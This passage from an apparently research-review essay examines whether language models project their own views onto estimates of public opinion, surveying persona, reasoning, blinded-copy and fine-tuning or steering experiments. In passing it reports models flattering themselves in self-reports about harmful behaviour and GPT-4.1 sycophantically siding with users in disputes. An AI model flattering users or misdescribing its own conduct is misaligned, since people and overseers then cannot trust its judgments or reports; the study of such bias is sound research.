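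The models ranked the items and situations somewhat differently under the two forms of the question, though they were about equally accurate under both. On six tests where a high rate is harmful, they also gave lower rates for themselves than for agents in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they had the exact questions. With only a description, for example, a model that expected agents in general to lie 40 percent of the time might put its own figure at 25 percent. But on a test of ability, the models gave themselves higher scores than agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is descriptive.

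The two kinds of answer might overlap because the model has a general theory of how AI assistants behave and applies it to itself, with a flattering adjustment. The model might instead start from its own disposition and assume that other agents are similar but a little worse, which would be projection. Or it might have learned both answers from the same writing about AI. *Strangers to Themselves* favors the view that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text.

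The best evidence for that view is that the model's answers did not fit its own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, as they should have if it knew its own tendencies and projected them onto other agents. But the model could still be projecting from a mistaken self-image. A model that wrongly says it never lies could use that answer as a starting point for estimating how often other agents lie. Only an intervention on the model's self-image could show whether this is happening. If the model is projecting, Dawes's argument might even justify it, since the model is itself an AI agent.

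The flattering shift could also distort the three statistics, because any adjustment models make to look good in their first-person answers changes s but not p. Adding the same amount to every first-person answer would leave the correlations unchanged, but the models adjusted downward for harmful behavior and upward for ability. On a mixed set of questions, this could weaken the correlation between s and p and hide some of the projection.

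### Errors in the direction of kindness

Researchers can also ask whether a model's errors lean towards the values its developer tried to instill. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, using 406 questions, mostly from large surveys such as the World Values Survey. They gave each model the demographic profiles of real respondents, had it answer as those people, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

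The main measure orders the N options of each question from least to most benevolent and gives option i a weight of i/N. The bias is the average weight of the model's answers minus the average weight of people's answers. On a question with four options, if 10 of 100 simulated respondents chose an answer one step more benevolent than their real counterparts did, and the other 90 matched theirs, the bias would be 0.025.

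The models had a slight bias towards benevolence, averaging 0.027. It was larger on questions about avoiding harm (0.066) and on questions where one answer is more socially approved (0.059), and close to zero on questions about softening emotions. The bias was towards benevolence in 83 of the 108 combinations of model and question type that Li and colleagues count. They count 18 models, though their main table lists 23.

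To see where the bias came from, Li and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions were more benevolent at four of the five sizes, with the largest increase at 32 billion parameters, and slightly less benevolent at 3 billion. In the later Qwen3 family, the bias rose from almost nothing in the smallest model to a clearly positive value in the largest. Across all the models, however, those with better scores on a difficult knowledge test had slightly less bias, although the relationship was weak.

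Li and colleagues also rewrote the profiles to describe antisocial, selfish people who tolerate harm, and had three of the models play them. The answers became less kind on questions about fairness, emotions and other people's motives. But on questions about helping others, avoiding harm and social approval, the models' answers were still at least as benevolent as the average real respondent's. Li and colleagues conclude that these models have lost some of their ability to imitate unkind people. Another possible explanation for the social approval results is that real selfish people may also give respectable answers to a pollster.

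Results from a different task suggest that the ability may be intact but seldom used. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models simulate respondents rating the motives of a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud. Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models gave more weight to concern for others, and less to self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague, than real respondents did. In a similar story with open-ended answers, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people mentioned a hostile motive, while Gemma did so at most 1 percent of the time. Adding a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 percent.

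Neither study shows that the models were projecting their own kindness. Wu and Shi did not measure the model's own stance separately. Li and colleagues came closer by having three models answer as themselves, play a person, or predict which option that person would choose. The models' own answers were the kindest, followed by the role-play and then the predictions, which were still kinder than people's real answers. A model that started from its own stance and adjusted part of the way towards the person's would produce this pattern. But Li and colleagues compared only averages and distributions, and did not check whether a model overestimated other people's kindness on the same questions where its own answers were unusually kind.

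The results of removing the bias hint at how much of a model's default answer is error. The method divides each answer's probability under a persona by the same answer's probability from an unspecified "survey respondent," with the divisor raised to a power between 0 and 1. In the model tested most fully, a power of about 0.5 brought all six types of question close to the human results, while a power of 1 made some answers less benevolent than people's. This may be because the default answer contains real information about people, so removing all of it overcorrects. However, the unspecified respondent is also a persona, and its answers may differ from those the model gives when speaking for itself.

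Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning can't distinguish projection from a common cause either, because training on examples of kind and careful answers could directly change both the model's own stance and its predictions of public opinion.

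## Prompts that give the model a side, and prompts meant to keep its side out

Since correlations can't establish whether a model projects, experimenters have to change the side it takes. The simplest way is to write a side into the prompt. Choi and colleagues did this between February and June 2024 with GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. All four date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now several generations old.

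### Forty students with an assigned choice

The experiment reused the four stories from the 1977 study of the false consensus effect. A system prompt gave the model a name and described it as a male or female undergraduate who was Korean or European American. There were ten names for each combination of gender and culture, which made 40 personas.

At first the personas chose freely, but in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 picked the same option, so there was no one who had picked the other option to compare them with. The researchers therefore wrote the choice into the conversation where the model's reply would normally go, so that "Sign release," for example, appeared as the model's own earlier answer. The model then had to estimate, without giving reasons, what percentage of its "peers" would take each option. Each persona went through each story twice, once with each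 option.

The table shows how much higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen that option rather than the alternative.

| Story and option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 2 | Mixtral | People (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: individual papers | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket: sign the release | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
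| Space program: vote for cutback | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

(Choi and colleagues give 17.2 as the human gap for the space story, but that is the 1977 average across all four stories. The space story's own gap was 8.9 points, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed about twice the human effect there.)

The gap was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases, including Llama 2's one-point gap in the supermarket story. Significance is a weak standard here because the 40 answers were far from independent. The personas differed only in name, gender and culture, and the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

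The estimates themselves are more informative than the significance tests. In the term paper story, Claude 3 always said that 60 percent of peers would prefer whichever option it had supposedly chosen, individual or group papers. GPT-4 did the same in the space story. Such answers contain no information about students' attitudes to term papers or space exploration.

The traffic ticket story went differently. Claude 3 and Llama 2 estimated that 70 percent of their peers would pay the fine, almost regardless of the choice they had been given. When Llama 2's personas could choose freely, all 40 of them contested the ticket, so the model's estimate followed neither its free choice nor its assigned one. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training discouraged the models from predicting that people would resist a legal penalty. A simpler explanation is that the models had a definite idea of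 what most people do about a $20 fine and used it. (The idea was wrong for the Stanford students of 1977, of whom 46 percent chose to pay.)

Assigning the choices does not seem to have created the effect. In four cases, the personas had split when choosing freely, so the researchers could compare personas that had made different choices. The gaps were 20.0 points for GPT-4 and 20.5 for Llama 2 in the space story, 1.0 for Claude 3 in the ticket story, and 0.3 for Mixtral in the term paper story. All four were close to the gaps for assigned choices in the same stories.

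### What an assigned choice can show

Choi and colleagues never measured the model's own stance, which is different from a choice assigned to it. Their comparison measures how strongly the model's estimate responds to a sentence in the conversation, and it would cancel out much of the influence of the model's own stance. Suppose Claude 3 itself prefers individual papers, and this preference adds 5 points to every estimate it makes of their popularity. Without the preference, its estimates would have been 55 and 35 percent instead of 60 and 40, and the gap would still have been 20 points.

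The assigned choice may become the model's stance for the rest of the conversation, or the model may treat it as a fact about the student it is playing. The experiment doesn't test which of these happens.

If that second possibility is right, a model that accurately predicts what a student would say should show a gap, because real students do. Claude 3's estimates of 60 and 40 percent in the term paper story would then be a fair imitation of the real students' 67.4 and 45.9, and GPT-4, with its gap of 0.3, would have failed the test.

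The results for Korean and American personas give this reading some support. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Incheol Choi and Oona Cha, in which Korean students showed a larger false consensus effect than American students, at 39 points against 9 in the supermarket story and 29 against 14 in the term paper story. Some of the models reproduced this difference. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 showed an effect of 15.5 points for Korean personas and 1.0 for American ones, and Claude 3 showed 31.0 and 20.0. In the term paper story, Llama 2 showed 17.5 and 5.0. The only other significant difference in these two stories was for Llama 2 in the supermarket story, where the effect was 2 points larger for American personas. GPT-4's own view of supermarket commercials presumably doesn't depend on whether the prompt calls it Ji-woo Kim or Mary Smith. But a model that had learned how Korean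 and American students tend to answer, or had learned a stereotype about them, could produce this pattern.

More recent models can attribute mistaken beliefs about other people to the public. Powdthavee and Geiger used survey data from 125 countries, in which people underestimated the share of their compatriots willing to give 1 percent of their income to climate action by an average of 28.7 percentage points. In the fullest version of the prompt, they told the models the actual share for a country, asked them to estimate what people there believed it to be, and stressed that the two were different. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted an average underestimate of 27.3 points and Llama 4 Maverick predicted 24.0, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted only about 15 and 14.

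In the survey, people expected more willingness from others in countries where more people were willing themselves. The regression weight was 0.79 in both the survey and Claude's predictions. Powdthavee and Geiger interpret this as the model reproducing social projection. If a model can reproduce it for whole countries, a model playing one student could plausibly do so too.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the data are national averages. People in a country full of willing donors might expect generosity because they see it around them, so the weight of 0.79 may not come from individuals projecting their own views. Second, giving the models false figures for willingness raised their errors surprisingly little if they build their predictions mainly from that figure. The researchers replaced the true willingness with 15 percent in countries where most people were willing and 75 percent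 where most were not. The average error rose by at most 5.3 points, and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 for Claude. The study is therefore better evidence that models can reproduce the public's mistaken beliefs than evidence of how they do it.

A small change to the experiment by Choi and colleagues would help separate the two readings. The prompt could describe a student who chose group papers, then ask either what percentage of peers that student would expect to agree or what percentage actually would. If the model imitates students well, the student's choice should affect its answer to the first question but hardly change its answer to the second. If the choice moved both answers by 20 points, it would be affecting the model's own estimate of how many peers agree.

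### Adding arguments for and against the choice

In their second study, Choi and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the effect. After the assigned choice they inserted a short paragraph, written as if the model were explaining itself. It contained reasons for the assigned option, reasons for the other option, or a description of unicorns dancing their way to an ice cream party. Each model had written its own reasons earlier, and the paragraphs were all about the same length. These were the gaps in the supermarket story:

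| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument | Irrelevant paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 | 37.0 |
| Mixtral | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 | 40.0 |

(The 37.0 for Llama 2 may be a misprint, since the paper's own test finds no significant difference between it and 1.0.)

Adding an opposing argument made all four gaps negative. Claude 3 now gave a lower estimate for signing the release when it had "chosen" to sign than when it had "chosen" not to. Choi and colleagues conclude that opposing arguments can reduce the false consensus effect.

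They are right only in the sense that the gap is no longer positive. If a model kept its predictions separate from the side it had been given, its estimate would be the same in every column, and the gap would always be zero. A gap of −29.5 means that Claude 3's estimate depended on the prompt at least as much as before, but in the opposite direction. Across all 16 combinations of model and story, the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, was almost the same with an opposing argument (10.2 points) as with no argument (10.6). The gap became negative in seven cases, fell to zero in five and stayed at zero in two. For Mixtral in the term paper story, it rose from 0.9 to 27.3.

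The wording of the arguments is a likely explanation for the reversals. Most arguments began with a phrase such as "I chose" or "I would," so the prompt in the opposing condition showed GPT-4 answering "Sign release" and then explaining why it had chosen not to sign. Its estimates may have followed the most recent choice it seemed to have made.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the model has separated its own stance from its estimate of other people's views. An opposing argument cut GPT-4's gap in the space story from 20.0 to 0.0, but the assigned choice might have pushed the estimate one way while the argument pushed it back by the same amount. If so, a stronger argument would have reversed the gap, and a weaker one would have only reduced it.

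The paragraph about unicorns caused changes of similar size. It raised GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story from 8.3 to 19.5 and cut Claude 3's gap in the term paper story from 20.0 to zero. Because irrelevant text can apparently remove the false consensus effect, a researcher who tests any other prompt needs to compare it with irrelevant text of the same length.

### Asking for reasoning

Choi and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned, this time without adding any arguments. Each average below is the mean size of the gap, regardless of sign, across all 16 combinations of model and story.

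| Instruction | Average size of gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the estimate | 10.6 | 0.0 to 40.5 |
| Give the estimate and explain it | 10.6 | −0.9 to 32.6 |
| Give an estimate, then think step by step and estimate again | 6.6 | −20.0 to 15.9 |
| Think step by step, then review the reasoning and estimate again | 14.9 | −48.8 to 46.6 |

Thinking step by step worked best. It reduced GPT-4's gap in the space story from 20.0 to 0.3, perhaps because it led the model to consider how people actually feel about space programs instead of giving 60 percent to its own side. But it also moved the same model's gap in the term paper story from 0.3 to −20.0. The models in this condition gave a bare estimate before they began to reason, so they were reconsidering an answer, and the results might differ if they reasoned first.

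In self-review, the model had to reread its reasoning and make any changes that would improve its prediction. This made the gaps larger on average. GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5. Claude 3 seems to have heavily overcorrected for its supposed choice, since its gap went from 20.0 to −40.0 in the term paper story and from 0.0 to −48.8 in the ticket story.

Choi and colleagues say these results show that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect. It did so for some models in some stories, but nobody could know in advance which ones. The study also didn't check whether reasoning made the estimates more accurate.

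### Four other approaches

Researchers have tried other ways of keeping an unwanted influence out of a model's answers, though mostly to correct other biases.

| Approach | What the model sees | Task in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a base rate | A scenario that states, for example, a 25 percent acceptance rate | Estimating the chance of everyday events |
| Generate claims first | Summaries of views that people with each demographic trait might hold | Role-playing individual survey respondents |
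| Ask as an observer | "You are an impartial external observer" | Predicting whether a reply changed a real person's mind |
| Consult a blinded copy | The answer of a copy that never saw the biasing details | Making decisions about people and judging disputes |

The observer prompt was tested on predicting other people's views, and the claims method on role-playing them. The base rate and the blinded copy come from work on other biases. None of the four experiments measured the model's own stance on the same questions and checked whether that stance's influence fell.

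### Supplying a base rate

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of an outcome, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the opposite. The two should add up to 100 percent. For 14 of the models the total was too high, by 4 to 17 points on average, and for the other two, both Claude models, it was too low. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 optimism, but it shows that a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked to estimate, good or bad.

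In 15 control questions, the text either stated the probability or gave enough information to calculate it, and the discrepancy was zero for every model. Models apparently distort probabilities only when they have to estimate them.

A general warning had a smaller effect. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and that it should "actively correct" for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They describe this as removing about a third of the model's 10-point discrepancy, but the discrepancy comes from adding two estimates together, so the figures are not directly comparable. Krueger and Clement's warning to students about the false consensus effect achieved even less.

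For public opinion, a poll result is the equivalent of a stated base rate. A model can copy a result given in its prompt, but this solves the problem only for questions that pollsters have already asked. Giving the model a related figure, such as a poll from another city or from five years ago, is more useful.

The climate study tests this on predictions of what people believe. When the prompt gave only the country's name, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 7.6 points and Llama's by 8.1. When Powdthavee and Geiger added the country's actual willingness to contribute, both errors fell to about 5.4, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 9.0 to 13.8 and Gemini's from 13.0 to 14.9. The predictions of these two models stayed too close to the added figure, when they should have been well below it. A related figure can therefore be a better starting point than the model's own stance, but it can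 also introduce a new bias.

### Writing out several views first

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, tested a method called ClaimSim. It is based on the assumption that a model answering as someone else falls back on a single default view, and that adding other views to the prompt will weaken that default. For each of a respondent's traits, such as being male or having a middle level of education, the model generates five claims about the survey question and summarizes where they agree and conflict. It then answers as the respondent, with all the summaries in the prompt.

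Yu and colleagues tried ClaimSim on 100 people from the World Values Survey and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate. On the gender questions, GPT-4o mini gave the person's real answer 30 percent of the time with ClaimSim and 40 percent with a plain prompt. With ClaimSim, Llama 4 improved from 33 to 40 percent on the same questions but fell from 35 to 29 percent on politics. ClaimSim's overall distribution of answers was closer to the real one than the plain prompt's in five of the nine combinations of model and topic, and further away in four.

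One reason is that the claims come from the same model whose default they are supposed to weaken. On half of the questions, the claims were all on one side, whatever the demographic trait. For example, the models always generated claims in favor of governments having the right to keep public areas under video surveillance.

Conflicting claims did not always help either. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model generated a claim on each side of the question, then predicted that he would disagree. Yu and colleagues think further training may be necessary to change a model's default view.

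In this test, the model played a role and had to pick one answer. ClaimSim might do better if the model instead had to estimate what percentage of people hold each view, because it could then use all the claims. But the arguments in the experiment by Choi and colleagues changed the estimates a lot, with no sign of making them more accurate. If a model happened to write more persuasive claims for its own side, ClaimSim could bring the model's stance back into the estimates.

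### Asking an outside observer

A model playing a person has to answer as that person, while a model acting as an observer only has to predict what the person will say. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared the two on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds, so the researchers knew which replies had worked. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the poster and one that had not.

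Eight models judged the replies under two prompts. The first told the model it had written the original post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The second told the model it was an impartial observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The prompts were otherwise worded almost identically.

Answering as the poster, the models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Some predicted persuasion too often and others too rarely. Answering as observers, all eight predicted persuasion less often than they had as the poster, and each now made far more errors by missing successful replies than by counting unsuccessful ones as successful.

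Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most:

| Prompt | Missed real persuasion | Predicted persuasion that did not happen | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| As an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 46.8% |

The observer prompt thus replaced one bias with its opposite and left this model slightly less accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to concede because it is responding to the argument directly, as models often do with users, whereas a model playing an observer isn't under that pressure and predicts by default that people won't change their minds. They also found that the features that made replies persuasive under the observer prompt mostly matched those that persuaded real people more closely than the features under the poster prompt did. For example, the relative importance of the original post's length was closer.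 The observer prompt may therefore have led the model to use somewhat better evidence but set too high a threshold for predicting that someone was persuaded.

This doesn't show whether the observer prompt reduces projection, because the researchers would also need to know which side each model itself takes on the original post. A model that projects should predict persuasion more often when it agrees with the reply than when it disagrees, and a successful observer prompt would shrink that difference.

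Direct predictions still have advantages over role-play. Gong and colleagues found them more accurate on policy questions, and Li and colleagues found them less biased toward kindness. An observer prompt also removes the ambiguity in the student experiment, because the model isn't playing a character whose false consensus it could imitate.

### Consulting a blinded copy

The most direct prompt would tell the model to set its own opinion aside. None of these studies tried this on predictions of public opinion, but Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried similar instructions about race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the race and gender of the person involved. They also asked the same questions with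 race and gender removed, which showed how each model would have answered without that information.

The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and this blind answer, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes." A distance of 3.85 means the odds differ by a factor of about 47.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
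| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Remove them from the text, then answer from the new version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without the information, and asking them to imagine not knowing it had the worst result. The instructions did partly even out how the models treated different groups on average.

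Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. A model could remove the person's race and gender, submit the rest, and read the copy's answer. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 did this in only 24 percent of cases, and it sometimes left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender. But when the researchers supplied a properly blinded copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it, and their answers were closer to the blind ones than with any other method.

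The results were weaker when the unwanted influence was sycophancy. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing dishes, with one side labeled as the user's. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the user on average, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party instead. A blinded copy read the same accounts with the parties labeled "Person D" and "Person Q." GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this difference as evidence that some of the sycophancy is intentional.

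Having a blinded copy predict public opinion could keep out any side that appears in the conversation. If a council employee writes "we strongly support the four-day week," a copy that receives only the question about public support can't be influenced by that remark. Blinding would also have eliminated the gaps in the student experiment, because a copy that never saw the assigned choice would give the same estimate in both conditions, apart from random variation.

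A fresh copy doesn't remove the model's own stance, however, because it has the same weights and therefore the same tendency to support or oppose a four-day week. The researchers could remove race and gender by deleting them from the prompt, but deleting text can't remove a view that comes from training.

### How to tell whether a prompt works

A prompt separates a model's own stance from its predictions only if it reduces the stance's influence without making the predictions less accurate against survey data. Either measure alone could be misleading. For example, a prompt that made a model answer "50 percent" to every question would remove all influence of its stance, but the predictions would be useless.

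The measures can conflict, as the example of five invented policies in the section on correlations shows. In that example, the projecting model moved its estimates toward 50 and also shifted them in the direction of its own stance.

| Prompt | Coefficient on own stance | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.20 | 3.2 points |
| A prompt that makes every answer 50 | 0.00 | 12.0 points |
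| A prompt that removes only the effect of own stance | 0.00 | 4.8 points |

The last prompt removes projection completely, but the average error rises from 3.2 to 4.8 points. The model's views mostly resemble the public's, so projection had been offsetting some of the hedging. This illustrates Dawes's point that one's own answer is useful for predicting other people's. To pass the test, a prompt would also have to make the model hedge less, perhaps by getting it to recall relevant polls before it answers.

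The average also doesn't show the most important case, the congestion charge, which is the only policy on which this model and the public take opposite sides. Removing projection there cuts the error from 6 points to 4. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions where the model agrees with the majority and questions where it doesn't.

A fair test also needs a few precautions:

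- The researchers should measure the model's own stance in separate conversations without the new prompt, so that they use the same stance scores for every prompt they compare.
- They should include a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, because of the unicorns.
- They should look for a fall in the coefficient and not insist on zero, since a common cause can keep it above zero even after a prompt has removed all projection.
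- The surveys should be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise a prompt could pass by helping the model remember published results, which would be no help with a question that no pollster has asked.

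## How to test whether predictions follow when a stance is changed

A barometer's reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain how an intervention can separate a cause from a mere correlate. If someone sets the dial to a random value, its position no longer depends on air pressure and stops predicting storms. If it still predicted them, the dial would have to be affecting the weather.

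Training text may have shaped both a model's stance on a four-day week and its estimate of public support for one. But if an experimenter changes the stance for reasons unrelated to public opinion and the estimate then changes too, the training text can't explain that change.

The experimenter should toss a coin for each policy to decide whether to increase or decrease the model's support for it, so that the direction doesn't depend on the policy's popularity. Suppose the training also made the model hedge less, which would raise its estimates of public support for popular policies. An experimenter who had increased the model's own support only for popular policies would mistake the higher estimates for projection.

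The change must also affect the estimate only through the stance. The encyclopedia calls such a change "surgical" and gives the placebo effect as a counterexample: patients who take a drug may recover faster even though the drug itself does nothing. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on people's minds are likely to be "fat-handed and soft," meaning that they change several things at once and only nudge their target. Fine-tuning and steering have the same faults. Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold other factors fixed only for groups, which reveals little about any individual. Experimenters with models have an advantage here because they can give the treatment and the control to identical copies of the same model.

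### The procedure and the projection slope

1. Measure the model's own stance and the opinions it attributes to several groups, on the target policy and on many other questions, in separate conversations.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one to change its stance on the target policy, and give the other similar training that leaves the stance alone.
3. Ask both copies all the questions again.
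4. Subtract the changes in the control copy from the changes in the other.

The projection slope is the remaining change in the attributed opinion divided by the remaining change in the own stance. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Before | After stance training | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for a four-day week | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Estimate of public support | 55 | 65 | 59 |

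Stance training raised the stance by 50 points and the estimate by 10. Control training left the stance unchanged but raised the estimate by 4 points. The slope is therefore (10 − 4)/50 = 0.12. Without the control, it would have appeared to be 10/50 = 0.20.

If the relationship is linear, a slope of 0.12 means that a shift from complete opposition to complete support would raise the model's estimate by 12 points. By Dawes's reasoning, a difference of that size could be justified for a member of the public who had already heard from about seven other people, but not for a model that has learned the result of one good poll.

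The slope measures the same influence as the regression coefficient in the correlation test, but a common cause can't inflate it. The misinformed model in the earlier invented example would have a slope of zero, because changing its stance would not change its impressions of the public.

Experimenters should measure the stance again after training instead of assuming it reached the intended level. A similar problem arose in *Strangers to Themselves*, where fine-tuning models to predict their own behavior also changed that behavior, so the predictions had to be compared with new measurements.

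The stance also needs to move a long way, because a 3-point error in the estimate puts the slope off by 0.06 if the stance moved 50 points but by 0.60 if it moved 5. Testing several sizes of change also helps. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered models at five strengths, sampled four answers per prompt at each, and fitted a line through the results. An experimenter could move a model's support to 45, 60 and 80 and check whether its estimate rises in proportion.

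The experiment can also be run in reverse, by changing what the model believes about the public and checking whether its own stance follows. The effect in one direction can differ from the effect in the other. For example, Ong and colleagues found that steering a small Gemma model to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

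### Choosing the control

Comparing the retrained model only with the original can mislead. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to favor sports teams from coastal states and another to favor teams from the American South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but they gave similar political answers to each other, and both differed from the original. For example, the original rated its support for the immigration agency ICE at 5 out of 9, while both copies often rated theirs at 0. If Terry had trained only one copy, the teams it favored might have seemed to explain the change. Terry suggests that the training may have taught both copies to express opinions, which the original tended to deny having, or made them less coherent.

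The control copy therefore needs the same kind and amount of training, but bland text isn't necessarily neutral. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. Even the balanced answers moved the model to the right of its starting point.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used a better control. They trained models to give low ratings to one value, such as security, while repeating their original ratings of nine others. The control copy saw the same prompts but repeated its original ratings for all ten. On a scale from 1 to 6, the target ratings fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, while the other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6. A similar experiment on the four-day week could train both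 copies on the same several hundred policy questions and vary only the answers about the four-day week.

Training a third copy to oppose the policy would also help. Comparing it with the supporting copy would cancel out any effect of opinion training that doesn't depend on the opinion.

For steering, researchers often use random vectors as the control. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested eight random vectors per model and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from their average. This rules out the possibility that any push would have done the same. But random vectors hardly do anything. In the study by Ong and colleagues, they changed scores on a four-point scale by about 0.007, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect of a meaningful vector,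 so subtracting their effect would remove almost nothing. A vector that changes the model's opinion on an unrelated subject by a similar amount would be a more demanding control.

### Rival explanations

Even with a good control copy, the estimate might change for reasons other than projection.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model leans more towards "yes" or high numbers | Reverse-worded questions |
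| The model has become more positive or negative about everything | Questions on unrelated subjects |
| The model has lost knowledge of public opinion | Factual questions about surveys |
| The training text implied what people think | An audit of the text, or text saying that most people disagree |
| The model has taken on a different persona | The same questions under several system prompts |

A model trained to answer "Yes, I support it" might say yes more often in general, or give higher percentages. The experimenter can check for this by asking what share of people support the policy and, separately, what share oppose it. Suppose the first estimate rises by 10 points and the second by 4. A real change in the estimate would raise one and lower the other by the same amount, while a lean towards high numbers would raise both. If the lean raises both equally, 3 points of the 10-point rise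 are a real change and 7 come from the lean. Questions about the model's own stance need the same check.

Models may instead lean towards rejection. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no," regardless of what "no" means. The counts better fit a tendency to reject whichever option the question suggested. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose between two options, it picked the first 2,915 times out of 3,394. It accepted that option only 2,003 times when asked whether the option was correct, and 1,390 times when asked whether it disagreed with the option.

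An intervention can also change how readily a model agrees with any statement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B to agree less with users' opinions and asked it about both sides of each topic. The model also became 20 percent less likely to agree with true statements, such as "the Earth is round." Asking only about the false side would not have revealed this, because the model almost never agreed with the false statements even before steering.

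Enthusiastic training text might make a model more upbeat about everything, including how popular things are. If so, its estimate of how many people enjoy jigsaw puzzles should rise. As a control, Graham and colleagues asked the model questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The answers barely changed, even though the economics training had shifted the model's views on subjects such as criminal justice.

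Experimenters should also measure the model's own stance on the unrelated questions, since training may have shifted it. If training on the four-day week raises the model's estimate of support for rent control, the cause might be tone. But if the model has also come to favor rent control, projection could explain the higher estimate. The most informative questions are those on which the model's own stance hasn't changed.

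These checks have to be repeated for each model, because the same intervention can have opposite side effects in different models. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that steering against one type of hallucination moved a Gemma model's political answers to the left and a Llama model's to the right. The paper summarizes side effects as the square root of the average squared change on everything the steering was not meant to affect, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

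An intervention could erase poll results that a model had learned, leaving it to give estimates near 50 percent. For a policy with 30 percent support, the estimate would rise, which would look like projection if the model's own support had risen too. Graham and colleagues and Nie and colleagues tested their models on mathematics and found no serious damage, but a model could still do arithmetic after losing poll results. A more relevant test would measure recall of well-established survey results on other subjects.

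*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that the intended effect of steering and its side effects generally grow together. The strongest interventions give the most precise slope because they move the stance furthest, but they are also the most likely to damage the model.

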